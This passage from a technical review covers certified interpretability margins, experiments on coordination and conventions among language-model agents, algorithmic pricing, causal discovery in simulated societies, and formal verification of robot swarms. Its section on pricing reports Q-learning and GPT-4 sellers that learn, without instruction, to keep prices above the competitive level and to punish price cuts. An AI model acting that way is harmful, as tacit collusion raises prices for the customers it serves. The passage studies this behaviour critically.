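With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so an explanation that succeeds in 98% of the tests has a true average of at least about 93.7%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 tests. With only 50 tests the margin is 19 points, so even if the 50 prompts in the spider experiment were a random sample, a measured rate of 70% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 89%.

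Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when the figure looks good, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee uses a margin of error that stays valid however often they check. The simplest version is wide, at 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A more elaborate version gives a narrower margin when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

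Evaluators may also look for failures by testing suspicious interventions more often than they occur in the declared population. The method then gives those tests less weight, so an intervention tested at twice its declared rate counts half as much each time. This lets evaluators concentrate on weak points without changing what the final figure means.

The certified score still depends on the declared population. Asiaee gives the example of replacing either 10% or 50% of an explanation's variables with values from another input. The second test is much harsher, so a high score on the first is little evidence of how the explanation would do on the second. A score certified on short factual questions does not cover long conversations. A certified explanation also may not be unique or informative. The flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks would also get a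 high certified score.

A certified average is also weaker than verification on every input. Miotti and colleagues checked all 512 possible inputs to their Game of Life circuit, so they know that it never makes a mistake. An explanation with a certified average of 99% could fail every time on one kind of input, if that kind makes up no more than 1% of the population. If a phrase occurs in one text in a million and always breaks the explanation, 18,400 random tests have less than a 2% chance of including it.

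## Experiments on groups of interacting learning agents

A whole language model can also be one part of a larger system. When several copies react to one another's choices, each copy's way of answering its prompt acts as a local rule, and the group may develop order that no prompt specified. Such groups are in one respect easier to study than the inside of a model, because their parts affect one another only through numbers, letters or prices, which anyone can read.

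### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, aiming for the ten numbers to add up to a hidden target. The agents then hear whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

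Suppose the target is 84. An agent playing alone would use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. If all ten agents do this, they guess 25, 12, 6, 9 and 8, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90 and 80. They are then stuck, because ten 8s are too low and ten 9s are too high. To win, identical agents have to start guessing differently without discussing it, for example with six saying 8 and four saying 9.

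Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search. The persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt keeps the personas and adds an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust one's own guess "to complement the group". That instruction nearly describes the solution, so complementary roles are less surprising under this prompt than under the other two.

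Riedl scored each group for synergy in two ways. The group-level score is the practical criterion, with the group's total error as the macro variable. The pairwise score, which Riedl and Rosas also recommend, measures the synergy in the information that two agents' guesses provide about their next two guesses.

Riedl compared these scores with scores from scrambled copies of the same records. One test shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the round's total but removes any consistent roles. The score should fall if it depended on who guessed what. The other test disturbs the timing, so the score should fall if it depended on how the agents adapted to one another from round to round.

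The paper describes the timing test in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the test preserves each agent's own behaviour over time but breaks its alignment with the others, which would mean shifting the agents' records by different amounts. In the appendix, the test cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and shuffles the blocks for all agents together, which keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up each agent's own sequence. Under the appendix's version, agents that merely followed their own habits could score higher than the shuffled data without responding to anyone. Riedl partly guards against this by removing steady trends from the data and, in some checks, by subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that only do binary search.

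### Synergy under every prompt, stability under one

After Riedl removed trends and subtracted the scrambled baseline, the typical group-level score was above zero under all three prompts (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for plain, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for personas and 0.02 for thinking about others). The pairwise score exceeded that of the scrambled copies at the usual 5% threshold in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups told to think about others, whereas chance alone should give about 5%.

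The pairwise results depend on how Riedl processed the data. The main analysis records each guess only as high or low. When guesses were sorted into three levels instead, removing trends left clear synergy under the plain and persona prompts and none under the third (p = 0.991). Subtracting the simulated binary searchers gave the opposite result, with synergy only under the third prompt (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers the second comparison stricter, but the finding is not yet secure for any single prompt because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

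Riedl also measured how much information the current guesses of three agents give about the group's next error. This was about zero under the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive when the prompt asked agents to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). In Riedl's account, that last prompt moves the group from disorder into stable coordination. Synergy among three agents contributes little to this stability, though, since the guesses of all three gave no more information than those of the best pair among them.

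A group's error may be predictable and still large. For example, a group that swings between too high and too low is easy to predict but never wins. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly failed this way, yet their pooled result on this measure was highly significant. The pooled result was not significant for groups of Qwen3, a reasoning model, which won more than half their games.

### Too few significant groups

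For the group-level score, a group's p-value is roughly the share of scrambled copies that score at least as high as the real record. If there were no synergy, about 5% of groups should fall below 0.05 by chance, but only about 3.5% did. That seems to contradict the pooled result, which Riedl calculated with Fisher's method and which was below 10⁻¹⁶ for each prompt.

Fisher's method adds up −ln p over all the groups. The average of −ln p is 1 by chance, but must be about 1.7 for 200 groups to give a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶. When so few groups have p below 0.05, that average can arise in two ways.

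Most of the other groups could have fairly low p-values, nearly all between 0.05 and 0.4. A weak effect in most groups might produce these values, especially because shuffling blocks of two rounds leaves about half of all successive pairs intact, so the scrambled copies still resemble the original. The values could also arise because errors in every game tend to start large and then shrink. Shuffling the rounds destroys that trend whether or not the agents coordinate.

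Alternatively, a few extreme values could dominate the sum. Riedl used 200 scrambled copies for the main analyses, so if a group scores higher than all of them, the test can establish only that its p-value is below about 1 in 200. If the software recorded this as zero and replaced it with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁶, about five such groups per prompt would be enough to produce the pooled result.

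Riedl reports the 3.5% and the pooled result without explaining how they fit together. The robustness checks narrow the possibilities a little. With three levels per guess, 5.8% of groups fell below 0.05, and the pooled result was again below 10⁻¹⁶. For Llama 3.1 8B the share was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. A pooled p-value of 1 is as suspicious as one near zero, because it means that the individual p-values cluster near 1, which should not happen if the scrambled copies represent chance properly. The baseline may therefore be biased in different directions for different models. A histogram of the 600 p-values would probably settle this. Until someone publishes one, the pairwise test is better evidence of synergy than the pooled group-level test.

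### Whether coordination helped

The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
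| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With three of the four models, groups told to think about one another won less often than groups that only had personas. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning loops. For example, an agent would reason that 8 was too low and 9 too high, without concluding that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt that told an agent to repeat its last guess if it caught itself reconsidering more than once.

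The evidence that synergy helps GPT-4.1 groups comes from two statistical analyses of the first ten rounds. In the first, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary roles. The second, a mediation analysis, estimated that the instruction to think about others raised success by 0.034 through synergy (95% interval from about zero to 0.07, p = 0.053).

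That just misses the usual threshold, and Riedl calls it marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The analysis also must assume that nothing else affected both synergy and success, because Riedl randomized the prompts but could not randomize the synergy. The experiment is good evidence that prompts change how a group coordinates, but weak evidence that this coordination wins more games.

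### Names that a population agrees on

Agents in the guessing game share a signal about the whole group. Those in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) have no such signal. Two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its prompt describes a game with one other player and doesn't mention a population.

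At first, most pairs failed to agree. Several letters then became about equally popular, and one of them quickly took over. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all agreed on a letter by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations also reached agreement with 200 agents and with 26 letters to choose from.

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won far more often than others. When the list included A, the cause was obvious, because agents chose A at once and the population settled on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues closely examined a more interesting case, in which Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories showed no preference between the only two letters available, Q and M. On its first move an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with a fair coin over 10,000 trials. On the second move the figure was 48.7%. By the third it was 56.3%,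 and whole populations then tended to settle on M.

The bias comes from how agents respond to certain memories. After a success, an agent nearly always repeats the name, and after a failure it nearly always switches. An agent that has failed twice has no clear guide:

| Own choices, then partners' choices | Chance of M next | If Q and M were treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M; partners chose M, Q | 54.9% | 54.9% |
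| M, Q; partners chose Q, M | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The two memories are the same except that Q and M have changed places. If the agent had no preference between the letters, it would have chosen M in the second case as often as it chose Q in the first (45.1% of trials). Instead, it chose M in 84.8% of trials.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, and that safety tests must therefore cover groups as well. The first claim needs qualifying, because they found the source of the bias by testing single agents, after giving them memories that a population would produce. With two names and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories. A tester could give each one to a single agent many times, record the probability of each answer in a table, and simulate the population from the table, much like running a cellular automaton from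 its rule table. With ten names there are 10¹⁰ full memories, so the tester would have to sample them.

### How many agents it takes to change a name

Once a population had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other name. The whole population switched if the share of committed agents was above a critical level; otherwise, the rest mostly kept the old name. In comparable experiments with people, the critical share was about 25%.

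For language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Names that tended to win from scratch were harder to dislodge. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents. The extremes are not quite comparable, because the 2% was one agent in Llama 3 populations of 48 with a memory of three rounds, while the 67% was 16 agents in Llama 2 populations of 24 with a memory of five. The other models also had 24 agents and a memory of five. The researchers limited the time, to 30 rounds for most models, so a smaller group might have succeeded eventually.

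The wide range matters more to an engineer than any one figure, because an engineer could not infer the critical share from the human experiments, and even within one model it depends on an arbitrary choice between two letters.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arise spontaneously. They point out that after a successful match, the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the matched word, so repeating it is trivial. They also argue that the models were trained on the scientific literature about such games and may be reproducing its findings. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would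 converge.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that narrowing the options is a standard part of this kind of experiment and explains only why one pair agrees. If every pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would stick to different names and the population would never agree. They also asked the models whether they faced one player or many. The models always said one, so they were not knowingly following a script for populations.

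Their strongest evidence is the committed minority, because it is an intervention. A model carrying out the textbook strategy would keep a name that everyone already shares, but these populations gave it up, so the models were not following a fixed script. They could still have a general habit, perhaps learned from training data, of switching to whatever name a partner has just used. Such a habit would explain why agents coordinate at all. The lopsided response to Q and M explains which name they choose, wherever the habit came from.

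### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Agents can also coordinate in ways that harm others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), where s is the pair of prices from the last round and a is the price it might charge next. After each round it updates one entry:

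Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new pair of prices and the maximum is over the possible next prices a′. The learning rate α sets how quickly estimates change, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but early on it often tries others at random.

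The sellers could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they still learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, pairs of sellers typically ended between 0.7 and 0.9. Groups of three reached 0.64, and groups of four reached 0.56.

The sellers might have kept prices high because they failed to discover that undercutting pays, so high prices alone do not show that they had learned to collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, found that algorithms which give no weight to future profit can also reach prices close to the monopoly level, if they learn only from the prices they charge. The threat of a later price war cannot deter such an algorithm from undercutting.

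After the algorithms had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and then let both algorithms continue. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back towards their old level. In most cases, the seller that had cut its price first ended up worse off than if it had not. Economists expect this pattern from collusion, in which each seller keeps its price high because the other would punish a cut. If the rival had ignored the cut, the high prices would have needed another explanation. The researchers could not have tested this using only records of the stable high prices, because those records contain no price cuts.

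Economists disagree about how far these results carry over to real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the algorithm in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues reply that firms could train an algorithm in simulation before using it. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion broke down when algorithms met rivals other than those they had trained with. The high prices seem to depend on two algorithms having adapted to each other, which would not happen if competing firms trained theirs separately.

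Language models weaken the objection about time because they come with general knowledge of markets and need no long joint training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave similar pricing tasks to agents based on GPT-4, which quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording substantially changed how high prices went, and the analysis suggested that worry about a price war was part of the cause. The simulated market was still much simpler than a real one, where demand shifts, sellers come and go, and outsiders can rarely force a seller to cut its price.

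### Inferring causes from simulated societies

A forced price cut tests one hypothesis that researchers already had, but in a simulated town or marketplace with dozens of language-model agents, they may not know which hypothesis to test. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for hypotheses. Its program takes an outcome for the whole simulation, such as how polarised opinions become, and produces a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

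A team of language models, separate from the simulated agents, reads background texts and proposes causes of the outcome. It turns each proposal into a quantity that the program can compute from the records, such as a ratio or a moving average. The program keeps a quantity if it improves predictions of the outcome and drops it if the others make it redundant. The remaining quantities should approximate the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting it.

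Statistics often cannot determine the direction of a causal arrow. For the most important uncertain arrows, CAMO runs pairs of simulations that start from the same state, use the same random numbers for the environment and the scheduling, and differ only in the value of the suspected cause. CAMO keeps the arrow if the suspected effect changes consistently, and revises the original hypothesis if the results contradict it.

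To check the graphs, Yu and colleagues built a food-delivery simulation around known causes, with 12 merchants, 41 customers and 20 riders. The outcome was how disordered delivery times became. They did not give CAMO the true graph, which has 13 arrows between recorded variables. With its best language model, CAMO found all 13 and added one incorrect arrow. With other models it made between two and nine errors, while a standard statistical method made 23.

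This is an impressive score, but much of the graph was guessable. One method that relied on a language model's reasoning, without statistical tests, made only seven errors. One version of CAMO made five errors, but it made 23 when Yu and colleagues removed the steps that read background texts and build hypotheses, and only ten when they removed the interventions. Prior knowledge about deliveries therefore contributed more to the score than the interventions did, and it would help less with an outcome that nobody has written about. The simulation also has a central dispatcher that assigns orders to riders, so its structure is not emergent in the strict sense.

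In two other simulations, the true graph is unknown. Yu and colleagues studied coordination among agents in Smallville, a small simulated town, and both polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages in AgentSociety, a larger simulation. For each outcome, they chose 12 interventions in advance, many meant to have little or no effect, and ran them all to see which had a significant effect. They then ranked the interventions by how strongly each method's graph connected them to the outcome. On average, three of CAMO's top five interventions had a significant effect on each outcome. The best rival methods averaged 2, 2.5 and 1.3.

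This checks whether a graph identifies useful controls, which is what an operator would want, but it leaves most of the graph's arrows untested. The ranking is also coarse. In Smallville, the 12 interventions act on only five settings, and a graph gives a large change to a setting the same score as a negligible one.

### Resetting a group

Researchers can record every move people make in a game, but they cannot restore a group of people to an earlier moment. A person who has seen a price war remembers it, so each new condition needs new participants, and differences between participants make the conditions harder to compare. With trained pricing algorithms, researchers can run the same pair from the same round both with and without a forced price cut. Flint Ashery and colleagues could give an agent any memory they chose and ask for its next choice thousands of times, without the agent remembering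 its previous answers.

The records also contain the agents' remarks about their choices, which people seldom supply for every move. One of Riedl's agents wrote that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". This may be the reason for its choice or only a comment on it. A researcher could delete the remark, let the agent choose again from the same point, and repeat this often enough to see whether 8 becomes less common.

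Exact repetition is harder with language models than with Q-learning, because language models generate text partly at random and a company may alter or withdraw a model. Yu and colleagues describe sharing random numbers for the environment and the scheduling, but these may not cover the models' text generation. Two runs could then diverge even without an intervention. Running some pairs without an intervention would measure this divergence, and an intervention should count as a cause only if it makes a larger difference.

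## Formal verification of swarms and other collectives

Formal verification aims to cover every possible run of a system, whereas restarting a simulated group from the same point thousands of times covers only the runs that somebody tried. Researchers have applied it to robot swarms, in which many simple robots follow the same rules and respond only to their neighbours. De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2018), in *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems*, explain that the robots' actions can interleave in so many orders that simulation often cannot explore them all. A rare failure can then go unnoticed until the robots are in use.

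### Searching every reachable state

The usual method is model checking. An engineer specifies a property the swarm should have and supplies a model that lists each robot's possible states and moves. A program then starts from every initial state and follows every permitted move until it finds no new states.

The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G(not blocked) states that a fire exit is never blocked, and GF(connected) states that a robot is in contact with others infinitely often. If the model checker reaches a state where the exit is blocked, it returns the path to that state, called a counterexample. For a property with "eventually", it looks for a loop that a run could follow forever without reaching the goal.

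The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots, which often makes model checking unfeasible for more than a few agents (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013). Ten robots that can each be searching, carrying or charging have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. If the robots are identical, the engineer can record only how many are in each state, which leaves 66 combinations.

Counting how many robots are in each state discards which robot is which. If nine robots are always searching and one is always charging, the counts are the same whether the robots take turns at the charger or one robot occupies it forever, so an engineer can't use them to check that every robot eventually charges. Counting also helps less when each robot has many states. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four directions and two modes has 200 states, so ten robots have about 10²³ joint states. Counting still leaves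 about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, because it can merge at most 3,628,800 joint states into one, the number of ways to order ten robots.

### Every size of swarm at once

A proof that a swarm of ten robots has a property doesn't show that a swarm of eleven has it. Parameterised verification is the problem of determining whether a property holds for swarms of every size, and no algorithm can solve it for every kind of swarm. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a method that works for some kinds.

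One way to verify a swarm of any size is to model one or more robots in full detail and replace all the others with a list of the states that at least one of them occupies. This list has the same form for ten robots or ten thousand. If a property holds in this model, it holds for every size of swarm. If it fails, the failure may be spurious, because the list allows behaviour that no actual number of robots could produce. The program then searches for a cutoff, a size beyond which adding robots never changes whether a property of this kind holds. Checking swarms up to the cutoff settles the question, but some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end.

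They tested the method on the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses contact turns round and drives until it is back in contact, then turns left or right at random and drives on. They checked whether every robot knows it will be in contact again and again, with the robots moving on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round at the edges. The program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots and 15 seconds to check a swarm of that size. The property holds for two robots but fails for three, and therefore fails for every larger swarm.

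This failure can be confirmed by hand. All the robots start in square 1 of a row numbered 1 to 5. All but one go east to square 2, and the last goes west and wraps round to square 5. It is now two squares behind the others, and its sensor reaches only one square. The group is in contact, so it keeps going east. The lone robot turns round and follows at the same speed, always two squares behind. With only two robots, both are alone, so they turn round and meet again in square 1.

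Checking larger swarms directly soon became impractical. Checking five robots took 197 seconds, and the program timed out at seven. The paper reports 2.76 × 10³⁴ states for five robots, which is probably a mistake, because it describes each robot as having at most about 4,000 states. Five robots would then have at most about 10¹⁸ joint states, and the rest of the model mostly records their positions.

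In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a property emergent if there is a threshold such that every swarm of at least that size has it. For one class of swarms, their procedure always finds a size beyond which either every swarm has the property or every swarm lacks it. This is possible because robots in this class receive only the set of actions their neighbours take, so they cannot distinguish one neighbour from three doing the same thing. Adding a robot that exactly copies an existing one therefore changes nothing for the rest, and a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can.

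They applied the procedure to the Beta algorithm, another rule for gathering robots, and calculated a threshold of 16 robots. They conclude that for 16 or more robots, "every robot knows that the swarm will eventually stay connected" is false. It would help to see the check on 16 robots in full, because the paper gives no running time for it and their tool had failed at seven robots on the alpha algorithm. They also conclude that the robots will not gather into a stable cluster. That is too strong, because a failed check shows only that at least one possible run never settles, and most runs might still settle.

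Real swarms also gain and lose robots as they run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues proved that verification is undecidable for these open systems too, though they found one class for which an algorithm always gives an answer.

### Probabilities in place of possibilities

Whether to use the alpha algorithm depends partly on how often it fails. If each robot picks one of the four directions at random, the probability of the start that strands one robot is 19% (12 in 64) with three robots, but only 0.004% with ten. Other starts may also lead to failure.

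Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each move and calculates how likely a property is to hold. Suppose that at each step a searching robot has a 20% chance of meeting an obstacle and, if it meets none, a 10% chance of finding something to carry. The robot therefore starts avoiding an obstacle with probability 0.2, picks something up with probability 0.08, and keeps searching with probability 0.72. From these probabilities, a model checker can calculate the chance that a robot picks something up within 100 steps, without estimating it from sample runs.

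Analysts of large swarms often track only the average number of robots in each state. The calculation then takes no longer for a thousand robots than for ten, but the average hides variation that matters for safety. An average of half a robot at a fire exit could mean one robot there half the time or five robots there a tenth of the time. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* addresses the verification of probabilistic swarms of unknown size. That problem is also undecidable, and their procedure solves only some cases.

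### Continuous time and motion

A grid of squares leaves out most of the physics of a moving robot. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) use hybrid automata, which combine a robot's discrete modes with equations for quantities that change continuously, such as its position or a clock. No algorithm can determine exactly which states every hybrid automaton can reach, so their tools calculate a larger set that is certain to include them all. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state, but if the set does contain one, the system may still never reach it.

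The robots in the case study learn to flash in unison, in the sense that they adjust to one another as they run. Each robot has a clock that rises from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets the clock to 0. Each of the other robots then multiplies its clock by a fixed factor, such as 1.3, or resets it to 0 if the result would be 1 or more.

Suppose two robots' clocks start at 0 and 0.5. The second robot flashes and resets after half a unit of time, and the first jumps from 0.5 to 0.65. The first therefore flashes after another 0.35, when the second is at 0.35 and jumps to 0.455. The gap keeps shifting until the ninth flash, when both clocks reset together. The robots then flash in unison, although no rule refers to a common rhythm.

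At first the tools could handle at most seven robots, and not for long enough to show that the robots synchronised. After several improvements, Schupp and colleagues verified synchronisation for 280 robots in under four minutes, but only from one exact set of starting values. When they let each clock start anywhere in a range 0.01 wide, they could verify two robots but not three within a minute. With ranges, the program often can't determine which robot will flash next, so it has to follow every possible order.

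The difference between exact values and ranges matters because some starts never lead to synchronisation. If two robots' clocks start at 0 and 13/23, the second robot flashes after 10/23 of a unit, and the first jumps from 10/23 to 1.3 × 10/23 = 13/23. The robots have swapped clock values, and they alternate for ever. In practice a tiny error would grow with each flash and break the pattern, so real robots would probably still synchronise. But the claim that they synchronise from every start is false, and checking 280 robots from one start could not reveal that.

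### A swarm in a cloakroom

A formal model, a simulation and a test on real robots each leave something out, so engineers can check each against the others. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, call this a corroborative approach. They tried it on five robots that fetch coats and bags in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square. Each robot wanders at random until it finds one of three carriers (small platforms for the belongings). It then lifts the carrier and wanders on until it reaches a deposit area.

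One requirement protects the fire exit. No robot may enter a red zone in front of it, and at most one may be in the amber zone around that. Under another requirement, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area, so with five robots, none may do so.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one with realistic physics, and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They built their formal models from the simulation data and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The models from both simulators and the tests on real robots all showed that the robots break the fire-exit rule. But the average times differed considerably:

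| Seconds out of 200 | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

In the model built from the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone in only 14 of the 200 one-second steps. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements, differences between the simulators, and small inaccuracies that build up over a trial. They expect the gap between simulation and reality to shrink with more trials, but physical trials are expensive. The gap may also shrink less than they expect, because all three times were longer on the real robots, one of them four times as long, which suggests a consistent difference. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots at times, once for 22.8 seconds, which could have made the measured times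 too long or too short.

The researchers built the formal models from the simulation data, so the models add less independent evidence than "corroborative" suggests. They first averaged the data over all the trials. The reported results for the red zone, 14 out of 200 and 46 out of 200, look like those of a model with a single unbranched sequence of 200 states. If so, PRISM's check of "all possible runs" covered one averaged run and could not have found a failure that was missing from the data.

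The agreement about the fire exit was also fairly easy to achieve. Nothing in the robots' rules keeps them away from the exit, and the red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly and independently over the whole room, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The researchers plan to add a rule for avoiding the exit, which would make the test harder. A simulator that underestimates time in the red zone by a factor of five could then miss violations by real robots.

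Work on the formal models did reveal other problems. The robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their job, which could leave them dodging one another without making progress. Verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulator had no state for dropping off a carrier, so the designers added one.

### What counts as evidence in AERoS

The cloakroom requirements come from *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a process for arguing that a swarm is safe enough to use. Existing robot standards cover individual robots, but a swarm of individually safe robots can still block a doorway. AERoS therefore sets requirements for the swarm as a whole. It has six stages:

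1. Define the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements.
3. Decide what data and test conditions are needed.
4. Design the robots' behaviour and test it.
5. Verify it against the safety requirements.
6. Put it on the real robots and test them in realistic conditions.

At each stage the engineers produce documents that support a stated claim, and together these documents make up the safety case. They include the reasons for design choices, the assumptions behind each measurement and a log of verification results. The engineers choose a method to suit each requirement. They might use a probabilistic model to find how long robots stand still, but test broken wheels in simulation or on real robots, because a faulty wheel is hard to describe formally. They also list the ways they expect the deployed swarm to differ from the tested one.

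Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot justify certifying autonomous robots. AERoS accepts proofs and tests as parts of one argument, so an assessor must judge how well they fit together. Its numerical requirements make this easier, because anyone can check a rule that robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor.

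Some of the other numbers need more work. One rule requires fewer than one high-speed collision in a day without faults, which means zero. Another requires that such collisions increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots' radios are faulty, but a percentage increase has no clear meaning if the normal number is zero. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked through the entire process for a single example, and that the process doesn't cover robots that learn individually.

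### When the local rule is a neural network

People wrote the rules for all these swarms. A neural network that chooses a robot's next move is harder to check, because its inputs vary continuously and nobody can list them all. One option is to treat the network as a source of errors with known probabilities, as *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) does for a robot's learned perception. The calculated risk is then correct only if the error rates in the field match those in the model.

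A barrier certificate offers a stronger guarantee. It is a function B of the system's state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- The system can never move from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

A system that meets these conditions can never become unsafe, and nobody has to list its states. Suppose a robot drives towards the red zone at speed v, is at distance d from it, and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so take

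B = v²/2a − d

While the robot brakes fully, its stopping distance and its distance from the zone shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A robot that brakes fully whenever B reaches zero therefore never enters the zone. If the cloakroom robots could brake at 4 metres per second squared, they could stop from their top speed of 2 metres per second within half a metre, which is exactly the width of the amber zone.

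If a network controls the robot, the engineer has to show that it brakes in every state where B is zero. This is still hard, but it concerns one decision by one network instead of every possible run. If nobody can write B down, a second network can learn it from examples, but the engineer then has to check the three conditions for all states, because meeting them on the examples doesn't prove that they hold elsewhere.

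For the fire exit, one proof covers any number of identical robots, because each robot's B depends only on its own motion. Proving that robots won't collide is harder, because B then also depends on the other robots. A robot hemmed in on several sides may have no safe move, so the proof has to assume something about how crowded the swarm is or how the neighbours behave.

The same idea suggests a way to prove that an NCA keeps its picture. Each cell of the finished lizard is given a small range for each of its 16 numbers. The proof must then show that if a cell and its neighbours are all within their ranges, the cell's next values will be too. If this holds for every cell, the lizard stays within these ranges forever. On a 64 × 64 grid this takes 4,096 checks on one small network, which is far more practical than searching every configuration. The proof still holds when cells skip updates,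 because a cell that skips an update keeps values that were already in range.

Such a proof would also specify how large a disturbance the lizard can survive, which the eigenvalue test for a fixed state does not. But the checks could fail for a stable lizard, because separate ranges ignore how the cells' values vary together and so allow combinations that never occur. Schupp and colleagues had the same difficulty with clocks. Two clocks that start at 0 and 0.5 differ by 0.5 until one flashes, but separate ranges include the case where one is still at 0 and the other has reached 1.

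A proof that the 2020 NCA grows a lizard has to state which starting grids it covers, such as all grids within a given distance of the finished picture. It cannot cover every grid, because cells with no living neighbour stay at zero, so an empty grid stays empty.

Groups of language-model agents are much further from this kind of proof. Even if someone measured how an agent in the two-name naming game responds to each of its 1,024 possible memories, a population of 24 would have about 10⁷² joint states. Tracking only how many agents hold each memory would still leave about 4 × 10⁴⁸. Simpler averages might be manageable, but any result would apply to the measured responses and might not hold after the model is updated.

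### Differences between the model and the machine

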